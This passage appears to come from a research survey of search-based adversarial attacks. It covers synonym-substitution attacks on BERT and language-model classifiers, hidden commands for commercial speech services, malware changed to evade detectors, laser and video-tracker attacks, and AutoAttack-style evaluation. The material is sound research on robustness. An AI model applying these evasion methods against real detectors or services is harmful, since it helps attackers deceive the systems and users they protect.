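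Averaging reveals the outline because random differences between models tend to cancel out. Suppose each perturbation contains a shared pattern of strength 0.1 and independent noise of strength 1. Averaging 270 of them leaves the pattern at 0.1 but reduces the noise to 1/√270, or about 0.06, so the pattern becomes stronger than the noise.

Menn and colleagues found these outlines with three gradient attacks and two search-based ones, Square Attack and the one-pixel attack. The search-based attacks needed more computation to produce clear outlines, so the researchers tried them on only some of their 200 images. The result suggests that a search can weaken the features that both people and models use to recognize an object, even though the attacker sees only scores.

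However, the evidence for Square Attack and the one-pixel attack is visual, and the main measurements are for gradient attacks. With BIM, a simple iterative attack, people choosing from 20 labels identified the object from the averaged perturbation alone 80.7% of the time. Menn and colleagues also added the perturbations to the original images at ε = 0.02 and tested four models. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 63.3% with perturbations from one model and to 13.2% with the averaged ones.

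Even the fall in accuracy to 63.3% may involve little transfer. The single source model, a ResNet-50, was also one of the four test models. The drops in accuracy across the four add up to 74 percentage points, and the ResNet-50 alone could account for nearly all of that. The averaged perturbations avoid this problem because the researchers made them using 270 models that included none of the test models.

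Menn and colleagues then separated the part of each perturbation that covered the object from the part that covered the background. The object part covered less of the image but reduced accuracy more, to between 32.2% and 37.0% depending on the attack, compared with 60.6% to 69.0% for the background part. This supports their explanation that examples transfer when they damage features that many models rely on.

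The shared pattern in a single Square Attack perturbation may still be too weak to fool another model, and most attackers don't have 270 models to average over. But the work suggests that search-based attacks could produce much more transferable examples if the attacker searched on many models.

### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a model on many different images. To find one by search, the attacker can test each candidate δ on N images and lower the average objective:

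(1/N) × [L(x₁ + δ) + L(x₂ + δ) + … + L(x_N + δ)]

Comparing two candidates on 50 images takes 100 queries unless the attacker has saved one candidate's score. After the search, the attacker can add the result to new images without further queries.

Lapid and colleagues describe a 2018 attack by Wang, Shi and Han that evolves a population of perturbations. The attacker can add each perturbation to any image, so it has to work on more than one image to stay in the population.

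A universal perturbation that fools one model on many images may not fool other models. It can't depend on the details of one picture, but it could still exploit a weakness specific to that model. Researchers would have to test it on new images and new models to measure how well it transfers to each.

Broad, uniform patterns seem promising for both purposes. Gu and colleagues describe a gradient-based method from 2020 that encourages neighbouring pixels to change in the same way. When its inventors trained it on many images, it produced almost the same perturbation for every input, although they hadn't required this. QuEry Attack's random stripes also don't depend on the image. At ε = 12, the first set of stripes fooled VGG-16-BN on at least half of the images, but at ε = 6 the attack usually had to search.

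## Attacks on text, speech, software and other inputs

Wang and colleagues write that search-based attacks "can be extended to other domains beyond image classification" and give FeaCP's test on sentiment analysis as an example, but other work supports the claim much better. Researchers have searched for words that mislead text classifiers, sounds that speech recognizers transcribe incorrectly and changes that hide malicious software from a detector. Others have searched for the best way to shine a laser pointer at a road sign.

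### Four things to redefine

An attacker can make any pixel slightly darker and still have a valid image, but a word can't be adjusted by a small amount, and changing one byte of a program may stop it from running. Before searching, the attacker therefore has to decide which changes to allow, what limit to use in place of ε, what quantity to maximize or minimize, and where to start.

| Input | Typical moves | What replaces ε | Objective | Starting point |
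|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Swap a word for a synonym | Tests of meaning and grammar | True label's score, or similarity to the original | Original text, or one with random swaps |
| Speech | Change the sound wave or the pronunciation | Loudness of the noise, or perceived quality | Words transcribed correctly, or distance from the original | Original speech, or a recording of the target command |
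| Malware | Add content that doesn't affect what the program does | The program must still work, and often must not grow too much | Detector's score or verdict | Original program |
| Video | Change pixel values | Amount of noise in each frame | Overlap between two predicted boxes | Noise from the previous frame |
| Physical object | Change a light beam's colour, angle or position | What the equipment can produce | True label's score | Random beam |

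Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, describe the allowed inputs for a text attack as

S(x) = {T(x) such that Cⱼ(x, T(x)) is true for every j}

Here T changes the text, for example by swapping a word for a synonym. Each Cⱼ is a yes-or-no test, such as whether the new word is the same part of speech as the old one. A search needs only a way to draw candidates from S(x) and the model's answer for each. The attacker can run the tests without the model, so rejecting a candidate that fails uses no queries.

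Gradient methods are hard to apply directly to text. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to change those numbers to raise the loss, but the new numbers usually don't correspond to any word. If "good" is at (0.8, 0.1) and the gradient step ends at (0.7, 0.3), the nearest word may still be "good", leaving the text unchanged.

An attacker can instead use the gradient to choose which words to replace, but even this had little advantage in Yoo and colleagues' tests. They also ranked words by how much the model's score changed when they deleted or masked each one, and these simpler rankings matched or beat the gradient in 12 of 15 comparisons. Sound waves vary continuously, so gradients remain very effective against speech recognizers if the attacker has the model.

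### Searching for substitute words

Suppose a sentence has ten words and the attacker has five substitutes for each. Every word then has six options, including leaving it alone, so the number of altered sentences is

6¹⁰ − 1 = 60,466,175

At 100 queries a second, trying them all would take a week. A 150-word review with the same choices would have about 10¹¹⁷ versions.

A greedy search first tries all five substitutes for each of the ten words, which takes 50 queries, and keeps the substitution that lowers the true label's score the most. It then does the same for the nine remaining words, and so on. If it has to change every word, it uses 5 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 275 queries.

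An attacker can save queries by first ranking the words by how much the model relies on them. For a ten-word text, this takes ten queries, each with a different word deleted. The attacker then works down the list, trying five substitutes for each word, which adds at most 50 queries.

Greedy search can miss a successful combination of words because it keeps the best single substitution at each step. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the attacker wants to get this below 0.50. Three substitutions, A, B and C, lower it to 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 on their own, so greedy search keeps A. Adding B to A gives 0.65 and adding C to A gives 0.62, so the model still classifies the review as positive after two changes. B and C together would have given 0.45, but greedy search doesn't try that pair because it has already kept A.

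Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partly altered sentences at each stage. With a beam width of two, the attacker would keep both A and B, and would find B and C together in the next round. With a more typical width of eight, the ten-word sentence takes up to 50 + 8 × 225 = 1,850 queries.

Genetic and particle-swarm searches keep a population of altered sentences. In the genetic version that Yoo and colleagues tested, the attacker picks one word in each sentence, tries all its substitutes and keeps the best, then combines words from pairs of sentences. In the swarm version, the attacker tries every substitute for every word in each sentence, picks one of the results at random and mixes in words from the best sentences so far. With 60 sentences and 20 rounds, the formulas for the number of queries give about 6,000 for the genetic search and 60,000 for the swarm.

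### Comparing the searches at equal budgets

New text attacks often came with a new source of synonyms or a looser test of meaning, so a higher success rate didn't show that the search was better. Yoo and colleagues compared the searches with the same synonyms, tests and models for each. They attacked BERT, a 2018 language model, and an older type of network on Yelp business reviews and short film reviews. They also tested attacks on BERT when it was judging how two sentences were logically related.

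Success was measured at every budget up to 20,000 queries for a Yelp review and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both kinds of review, ranking the words first gave the best results with few queries. Greedy and beam search overtook it as the budget grew, while the genetic and swarm searches lagged. On the sentence pairs, ranking wasn't worth the queries it used, because the texts were short enough for the attacker to try everything.

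Without a query limit, success rates varied modestly but the number of queries varied enormously. The table shows results for BERT with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words. The query counts are averages for successful attacks.

| Search | Success, Yelp | Queries, Yelp | Success, film reviews | Queries, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
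| Ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and synonym source, the genetic search beat beam search only once and used more queries in 11. The swarm search's success rate was on average 1.2 percentage points higher than beam search's, but it used at least six times as many queries. Population-based searches therefore do worse here than they did with the one-pixel attack, where five numbers described each candidate. Each sentence in the population needs its own batch of trial substitutions, so the number of queries grows quickly.

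The source of synonyms affected the success rate much more than the search method did. On Yelp reviews, greedy search fooled BERT 39.5% of the time with one source and 93.2% with another. With any one source, the gap between the best and worst search methods was 17 to 24 percentage points.

### Text attacks that see only the label

Text attacks from 2026 focus on models that return only a label and on budgets of a few hundred queries. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts by swapping random words for synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can. It then repeatedly picks one of the words that the random start changed and tries a different synonym for it.

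LBA saves queries by judging each candidate before submitting it. The chance of accepting a candidate x′ in place of the current text x depends on

α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x | x′)] / [π(x) · g(x′ | x)])

Here π is high for a text that reads well, stays close to the original and changes a word whose replacement has often flipped the label before. The g terms adjust for how similar each text is to the original. If a candidate has 60% of the current text's π and the g terms are equal, α is 0.6. The attacker compares α with a random number and queries the model only if α is larger. The attacker therefore occasionally queries the model with a poor candidate, which helps the search leave a dead end.

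Guo and colleagues tested LBA on 500 texts from each of four datasets. The table shows the results for BERT at the smallest budgets.

| Dataset and average length | Queries | Success rate | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 20 words | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| News, 43 words | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| Yelp reviews, 152 words | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
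| IMDB film reviews, 215 words | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |

All the label-only attacks had the same success rate because they shared the random start, so this rate measures only how often random synonyms changed the label. LBA was better at repairing the text afterwards, leaving about 9 words changed in a typical IMDB review, compared with about 30 for the best rival. Its plain sampling also did better than estimating gradients in the space of word representations, as two of the three strongest rivals do.

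The label-only attacks also had much higher success rates than TextFooler, a score-based attack that fooled BERT on only 13.7% of short film reviews within 50 queries. This doesn't mean labels are more useful than scores, because TextFooler changes one word at a time and often ran out of queries, while a random start can change a third of the words at once and still count as a success.

Other recent results show the same trade-off between success rate and how much of the text changes. *PivotAttack* (2026), which also uses only labels, fooled one of the models on 50.6% of short film reviews with 100 queries, changing 5.1% of the words. With the same number of queries, LBA fooled BERT on 93.6% of such reviews but changed 12.4% of the words. The models differ, so these figures don't show which attack is better.

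Researchers have also used search-based attacks on large language models, including to test their safety training, and Dong and colleagues survey those tests. When Guo, Zhong and colleagues used three older language models as sentiment classifiers, LBA changed the label for between half and nearly all of the reviews.

### When a substitution changes the meaning

Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" in a review that describes "a cheap thriller" turns a criticism into a remark about price. If a classifier then stops labelling the review negative, it hasn't clearly made a mistake. Many synonyms change the meaning in this way, and a search is likely to find them because they are an easy way to change the label.

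Guo, Zhong and colleagues checked how often this happened by asking GPT-4o to label the LBA texts that had fooled BERT. It gave the original label to 66.2% of the short film reviews, 87.4% of the news texts, 94.7% of the Yelp reviews and 91.9% of the IMDB reviews. Counting only those texts as successes would cut the success rate from 90.7% to about 60% on short reviews, but only from 97.1% to about 92% on Yelp reviews.

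The corrected rates may be too low, because synonym attacks can also fool GPT-4o, and it mislabelled 8.5% of the unaltered short reviews. But people gave similar answers. Ten volunteers labelled 50 short reviews and 50 IMDB reviews that LBA had altered, and they chose the original label for 70.4% of the short reviews and 90.6% of the IMDB ones. Replacing a few words matters less in the IMDB reviews because they are longer, and the rest of the text still makes the opinion clear.

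Keeping the correct label is also a weak test of a text's quality. GPT-4o rated only 38.0% of LBA's short reviews and 15.5% of its news texts as fully understandable, and all the rival label-only attacks did worse. A person would often notice that something was wrong with such a text, even if its label was still correct.

Automatic tests can't settle whether an altered text keeps its meaning, because researchers choose how strict to make them. Yoo and colleagues point out that a looser definition of a valid text gives the search more candidates and so raises its success rate. On Yelp reviews, greedy search had a success rate of 93.2% with a source of synonyms that had no check on the similarity of each pair of words, and 39.5% with a source that had one. Text attacks clearly work, but their reported success rates depend partly on how loosely researchers define a synonym.

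### Speech recognition

A recording at 16,000 samples a second contains so many values that searching them one by one is hopeless, and random changes to them sound like hiss. Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, changed the pronunciation instead. Their attack, GATAS, uses a text-to-speech model that represents each phoneme, or basic speech sound, by 512 numbers. The attacker mixes those numbers with random ones:

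h′ᵢ = (1 − κᵢ) · hᵢ + κᵢ · noiseᵢ

The search chooses one weight κᵢ between 0 and 1 for each phoneme, so a sentence with 30 phonemes requires 30 numbers instead of 15,360. The text-to-speech model then turns the result into audio, so it still sounds like speech.

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues attacked Whisper tiny, a small speech recognizer from OpenAI, using only its final transcripts. They used an evolutionary search with a population of 100 to look for weights that made the recognizer miss many of the important words while keeping the audio close to the original. They tested 100 sentences, with up to 10,000 queries per sentence. They also ran the same search directly on the sound wave, and compared both searches with PGD, which had full access to the recognizer. Ten listeners rated some of the recordings from 1 to 5.

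| Attack | Transcripts changed | Average queries | Average time | Sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATAS | 98% | 5,067 | 222 seconds | 4.81 |
| Same search on the sound wave | 99% | 7,039 | 362 seconds | 1.24 |
| PGD, with gradients | 100% | 200 | 16 seconds | 3.73 |

Unaltered recordings scored 4.92, so listeners could hardly hear anything wrong with the GATAS audio. The search on the sound wave changed nearly every transcript, but only by ruining the recording. Both searches used the same algorithm and objectives, so the difference came from what the attacker chose to vary.

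The 98% figure is generous because it counts any change to the transcript as a success. In one example, "season" became "Caesar" and "hikes" became "Heiks", and neither error is dangerous. The original recordings also came from the text-to-speech model, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could alter a recording of a real person this well.

Getting a recognizer to output a chosen command is harder. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) does this to speech services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek using only their transcripts. Its attack, Occam, starts with a synthesized recording of the command and moves it towards a harmless recording as long as the service still transcribes it as the command. Image attacks that start from a picture of the target class use the same idea.

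A recording can have nearly 100,000 values, too many for CMA-ES to handle well at once. Occam splits them into groups and searches one group at a time while holding the rest fixed. The grouping changes during the attack, because values that affect each other early on may not do so later.

Occam succeeded with all ten commands on every service, using 10,000 queries per command on Google and 30,000 on the others. Boundary Attack and four other label-only methods did too, because they all start with audio that the service already recognizes as the command. The amount of noise left is therefore a more useful comparison. On average, the original sound had about 27 times the power of the noise Occam added, compared with 7 times for Boundary Attack and 5 times for CMA-ES without grouping.

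Even so, search may not be the best way to attack a commercial speech service. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a transfer attack built using several surrogate models. It succeeded every time on four online services without querying them beforehand, and the original sound had about 155 times the power of the noise. The tests used different services and recordings from those of the search attacks, but a difference of 10,000 or more queries per command is large.

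### Malware that still has to run

An attacker wants a malware detector to accept a malicious program, but an altered program is useless if it no longer works. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) therefore allows only changes that preserve what the program does. No size limit equivalent to ε applies here, because a program may still work after a large addition, while a tiny edit can break it.

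Attackers usually add material to a program instead of removing it, since removal is more likely to break the program. Some also limit how much they add. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) describes GAMMA, an attack that inserts content from harmless programs and balances evasion against the size of the addition. *PhantomCall* (2026) uses the detector's output to search over what to add to a Windows program and how much.

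Dong and colleagues describe AIMED, which evolves sequences of edits to Windows programs and checks validity within the search loop. Each candidate's fitness depends on whether scanners detect it, whether it still works when run in a sandbox (an isolated test computer) and how similar it is to the original. Running a program takes far longer than checking a synonym's part of speech, so the number of queries alone understates how long such an attack takes.

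Counting evasions without checking that the altered program is valid and still works inflates the success rate. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that 29.3% of attacks evaded its defended detector, but only 24.9% did so with a valid, working program. About one in seven evasions therefore gave the attacker no usable program.

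Success against a research model is also a poor guide to success against a commercial product. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) cites a 2024 attack that learned by trial and error which edits to make. The attack evaded one research detector 53.84% of the time and another, MalConv, 11.41% of the time, but it evaded leading antivirus products only 2.31% of the time on average. The paper also cites attacks that evaded commercial products up to 85% of the time, so no single figure describes how vulnerable malware detectors are.

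Attacks on models that process source code have a similar constraint, but it is often easier to satisfy. Renaming a variable usually leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, and the attacker can check this by running the program's tests. The search for new names is much like a search for synonyms. A function with four variables and 50 possible new names for each has about 6.8 million versions, so the attacker can rank the variables and try names for the most important ones first. A misleading name can still confuse a human reader even if the program passes its tests.

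### Following an object through a video

An object tracker draws a box around a chosen object in the first frame of a video and then follows it. *IoU Attack* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2021) targets the position of the box, because there is no class label to change. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 5 pixels, share 50 pixels and cover 150, so their IoU is 0.33.

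The attacker lowers

S = λ · IoU(new box, clean box) + (1 − λ) · IoU(new box, previous clean box)

where the clean boxes are the tracker's answers for the unaltered current and previous frames, and λ sets the balance between them. The attack on each frame works like this:

1. Start with the noise found for the previous frame, and make a very noisy copy of the current frame to serve as a direction.
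2. Try several random changes that keep the total amount of noise the same, and choose the one with the lowest S.
3. Move slightly towards the very noisy copy, adjusting the step so that S falls.
4. Repeat until S is low enough or the noise reaches its limit.

The sideways step followed by a small step in a fixed direction resembles Boundary Attack, but the noise grows instead of shrinking. Jia and colleagues call their attack decision-based because it uses only the tracker's final output. But that output is a box that can move by a few pixels at a time, so it gives the attacker gradual feedback, more like a score than a label.

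On 100 videos, the attack lowered a standard measure of overlap with the true position from 0.695 to 0.499 for the tracker SiamRPN++, from 0.671 to 0.592 for DiMP and from 0.672 to 0.517 for LTMU. The same amount of random noise lowered these scores only to 0.631, 0.659 and 0.622, so most of the damage came from the search. On another set of 60 videos, SiamRPN++ lost its target 314 times under attack, compared with 94 times on clean video and 145 with random noise.

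The attack averaged 21.2 queries per frame for SiamRPN++, 31.4 for DiMP and 54.2 for LTMU. At 30 frames a second, attacking SiamRPN++ takes about 640 queries per second of video. The attacker also has to run the tracker repeatedly on the same frame, which is practical with a recording but much harder with a live camera.

Reusing the previous frame's noise helped the attack in every test, though sometimes only slightly. On one dataset, leaving it out raised the trackers' combined score for accuracy and lost targets from 0.129 to 0.134 for SiamRPN++ and from 0.120 to 0.150 for LTMU. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the old noise is a good starting point that takes no extra work to find.

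### Shining a laser at an object

Changing an object in front of a camera is harder than editing an image file, because the attacker can't set individual pixels. In *Adversarial Laser Beam*, Duan, Mao and colleagues used a single beam of light described by five numbers: its wavelength, angle, position, width and brightness. They kept the wavelength within the visible range, 380 to 750 nanometres, and limited the width so the beam wouldn't cover too much of the image.

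The attacker photographs the object and adds a simulated beam to the picture. The search works much like SimBA, but over five numbers instead of 150,528, and the attacker can change each one more than once. The researchers also ran the search on shifted, rotated and noisy copies of the photograph to find a range of suitable angles, which helps the real beam work even if the attacker aims it slightly wrong.

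In simulation, the attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 95.1% of 1,000 ImageNet images, using 834 queries on average. The search had only five numbers to choose but often got stuck, so it needed 200 starts from random beams to reach that rate. The success rate was 72.8% with one start and 89.6% with 50.

Many of these successes needed little searching, however, because a bright line across a picture is a large change and is often enough by itself. One fixed yellow beam made the network misclassify 58.9% of a random sample of ImageNet images. That sample may have included images that the network already got wrong, which would be about a fifth of the sample at the network's usual accuracy.

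With real laser pointers, the attack worked every time indoors on a banana, a shell and a stop sign against a black background. Outdoors, it succeeded 77.43% of the time on a stop sign. These tests covered only a few objects, and Duan and colleagues say the method is still limited when the scene is moving, as it would be for a self-driving car. They think the attack is most useful in poor light.

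Training the network on images with random beams reduced the attack's simulated success rate from 95.1% to 77.2% and roughly tripled the queries to 2,576, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. The defence takes fairly little work because random beams are easy to add, and they cover a good share of what an attacker could do because a beam has so few numbers to vary.

### What carries over and what doesn't

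The optimizers needed the fewest changes. The laser attack takes its steps from SimBA, Occam adapts a CMA-ES method first used on face images, and genetic and swarm searches work on sentences once the attacker has defined how to combine two sentences. Attacks can also use a detector's output or a transcript as feedback, just as they use an image label.

Methods that rely on geometry are harder to adapt to other kinds of input. Binary search for the decision boundary works between two recordings, as it does between two images, but there is no midpoint between two sentences or two programs. LBA therefore moves back towards the original text by restoring its words, which gives it far fewer intermediate points.

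Researchers have to design new moves and a new validity test for each kind of input. In the tests on Yelp reviews, these affected the success rate more than the choice of optimizer did. An ℓ∞ limit on an image is easy to state and check, so two attacks with the same limit are comparable. Outside images, a success rate means little unless the reader knows which changes the researchers allowed and who or what checked that the meaning or function survived.

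## Using search to improve other attacks

The 2023 survey's last claim is that search-based attacks serve mainly to start or tune other attacks. Wang and colleagues give Square Attack as an example, which is odd because it works alone. Later researchers also treat it as an attack in its own right. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) lists it alongside Moon and colleagues' corner search and SignHunter.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to the survey's view, writing that what they call "custom" searches "assist attacks" by finding decision boundaries or vulnerable pixels. But that group includes Boundary Attack, which also produces finished adversarial examples by itself.

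### Square Attack's place in AutoAttack

The survey may have had AutoAttack in mind, a widely used test that combines Square Attack with three gradient attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced it because many defences had seemed strong only against badly tuned attacks. It has four parts, whose settings never change:

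- Two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stopped. It then resumes from the best image so far.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
- One run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

The two versions of APGD use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient can vanish when the model is extremely confident. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

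DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the three highest logits are 10, 8 and 5, with the true class first, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss at −0.4, so a defender can't hide the gradient by scaling up the logits.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if at least one of its four attacks succeeds, and no attack passes its result to another. Square Attack adds a check that doesn't depend on gradients, but it doesn't start or tune the gradient attacks. The table shows the accuracy of four defended networks under each attack. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

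| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% | 68.7% |

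Square Attack was the strongest or joint strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks. Against the defence by Xiao and colleagues, it found many errors that each gradient attack missed, while FAB found none at all. Square Attack was the weakest of the four on most CIFAR-10 networks. It added nothing on the five CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested with an ℓ₂ budget, because one version of APGD matched the combined result of all four.

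Square Attack also did poorly against defences that add randomness. Croce and Hein averaged 20 outputs per candidate to make the comparisons more reliable, but one such network still kept 78.6% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 48.8% under APGD with cross-entropy.

### Supplying a start

A search can also help another attack directly. It can find a starting point, tune the other attack's settings or invent a new algorithm.

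Label-only attacks that estimate gradients often start by searching for any misclassified image. Fu, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*, note that Sign-OPT can use several hundred queries on this step. RamBoAttack uses its block search later, to find a new starting point when the gradient estimator gets stuck.

In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran the fast gradient sign method on the output of a spatial attack, which rotates or shifts the image. Attackers usually choose the rotation by trying many, so this first stage can be a simple search. The combination gave an error rate 26% higher than running both attacks separately and keeping the better result.

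Some of that gain probably comes from allowing a larger change. When the attacks run separately, each image is either rotated or covered in noise, but the sequence can do both. The same problem affects the paper's most dramatic result, from a contest to tell birds from bicycles. Two leading defences had nearly 100% accuracy against the individual attacks, but close to zero against a sequence that applied artificial fog twice and then estimated gradients from queries. The sequence had no overall perturbation budget, so the result is a fair measure of robustness only if a person can still tell whether the image shows a bird or a bicycle.

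More often, another method helps a query attack by giving it a starting point, as in hybrid batch attacks and FTQ-PSO. Mao and colleagues included Square Attack among six ℓ₂ attacks that an automated search could combine into a sequence, but the best sequence found consisted of three gradient attacks and left Square Attack out.

### A learned controller for Square Attack

Tuning can improve Square Attack. The attack shrinks its squares on the same schedule for every image, whether or not the large squares are still helping. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, replaced that schedule with a controller that responds to the attack's progress.

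The controller consists of two small neural networks, each with two hidden layers of ten units. One sets the width of the next square, using the number of queries so far and a running measure of recent success:

R ← γR + (1 − γ) · r / 0.25

Here r is 1 if the last square improved the attack and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets how slowly old results lose weight. The other network sets the probability of drawing each of the eight colours and keeps a separate success measure for each.

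Yatsura and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent on a single CIFAR-10 model, using 1,000 images and 1,000 queries per image. Training rewarded the immediate improvement from each square. Once trained, the controller needs only the target model's scores. Here a gradient method tunes a search, which is almost the reverse of the survey's claim.

They then tested the controller on 16 other CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. The table shows how many percentage points the controller took off each network's accuracy, compared with the better of two hand-made schedules.

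| Queries per image | Average gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

With enough queries, the fixed schedules do almost as well as the controller, so its main benefit is saving queries. Targeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks are far from finished after 5,000 queries, and the controller made much more difference there. At that point, the standard attack had failed on 34.4% of all images with a ResNet-50 and 17.4% with a VGG-16, not counting images the network already got wrong. The controller reduced these figures to 12.1% and 3.5%.

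The learned rule keeps the squares large for longer when they often succeed. It also draws black and white squares about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% if all colours were equally likely. On one CIFAR-10 network, the size rule accounted for the whole gain at 500 queries. At 5,000 queries, it was no better than the original schedule, and the small remaining gain came from the choice of colours.

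### Finding the smallest budget that transfers

*HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) fits the survey's description better, because it uses a search to tune gradient attacks. Examples that transfer well often have perturbations that are easy to see, so *HORNET* searches for the smallest perturbation budget at which an example made on a source model still fools the target.

1. Run a gradient attack on the source model with a small ε, and submit the result to the target.
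2. If it fails, double ε and run the attack again. Continue until an example works.
3. Use binary search between the last failure and the first success, making a new example at each budget.
4. Keep the successful example with the smallest perturbation.

Suppose examples start to transfer at ε = 5.3/255. Doubling the budget from 1/255 fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. Repeatedly halving the interval between 4 and 8 then gives a success at 6, a failure at 5 and a success at 5.5, so seven queries locate the threshold to within half a level. The search varies only one number, regardless of image size. It assumes that a larger budget never makes transfer worse, which isn't always true.

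Wu and colleagues combined this search with 41 implementations of gradient attacks and tested about 1,700 combinations of attack, source and target. In one comparison, they made ℓ∞ examples on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and tried them on four defended ones. HORNET with PGD succeeded on 98.1% of images on average, compared with 75.2% for an older method that raises ε in equal steps. Six attacks that minimize the perturbation on the source model fooled that model every time, but their success rate was at most 5.6% on each of the four targets. This supports the earlier argument that an example just past one model's boundary is unlikely to fool another.

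The comparison favours HORNET in two ways. The six minimizing attacks got no feedback from the target, while HORNET could query it up to 20 times. The older step method stopped at ε = 0.3, and HORNET had a separate cap, so some of its extra successes may have used larger perturbations. A success rate means little without a tight limit on perturbation size. On ImageNet, HORNET with PGD reached 100% for every pair of networks in its main ℓ∞ results, so perturbation size is the more useful measure there.

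Most of the improvement came within five to seven queries. Choosing the best result from several source models raised success against the two hardest CIFAR-10 targets from 69.5% to 99.3% and from 53.5% to 98.6%, though this presumably required extra queries.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* describes an attacker who tunes how much weight a gradient attack gives to each of several surrogate models. The attacker changes one weight at a time, makes a new example and checks the target's response. In the paper's illustration, the attack starts with equal weights on three surrogates and succeeds on the sixth query, when one surrogate has 80% of the weight.

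### Searching over sequences of attacks

Mao and colleagues automated the larger choice of which attacks to run, in what order and with what settings. Each attack in a sequence starts from the previous one's output, and the attacker trims the total perturbation to fit the budget after each step. For each position, the search chooses an attack, one of eight budgets and one of eight step counts. With six attacks and the option of doing nothing, there are (7 × 8 × 8)³, or about 90 million, possible sequences of three.

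A genetic algorithm breeds these sequences and tries to lower

−(number of images misclassified) + α × (total number of steps)

where α sets the penalty for slow attacks. The best ℓ∞ sequence ran an attack that aims at several wrong classes for 50 steps, ran it again for 25, and finished with 125 steps of a gradient attack that uses a different loss. Attacks that work in similar ways added little to each other.

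| Network | Accuracy after AutoAttack | Accuracy after the best sequence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 49.25% | 49.18% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA | 41.44% | 40.69% |
| ImageNet, standard adversarial training | 40.03% | 38.21% |
| ImageNet, feature denoising | 21.54% | 19.27% |

The gains are small on CIFAR-10 and about two points on ImageNet. A ready-made sequence needs about 800 gradient calculations per image, compared with 4,850 for AutoAttack, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a sixfold speedup. But finding the sequence took three days on a graphics processor, so it saves time overall only for someone who reuses it many times.

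Mao and colleagues also report that the genetic algorithm beat a random search, lowering accuracy to 49.18%, compared with 52.09% for the random search. The random search tried only 100 sequences and took eight hours, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better given equal time.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) extends the search to loss functions and changes to how the attacker processes the network. The search runs separately for each defence, and on 10 models it found 3% to 50% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On a smaller scale, Duwe and colleagues used automated configuration to set the parameters of DACES.

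### Searching for new attack programs

Fu and colleagues searched for the attack algorithm itself. Their system, AutoDA, keeps Boundary Attack's overall loop but replaces the rule that proposes the next image. Each candidate rule is a program of up to 20 operations, such as adding two vectors or computing a vector's length. Its inputs are the original image, the best adversarial image so far, random noise and a step size.

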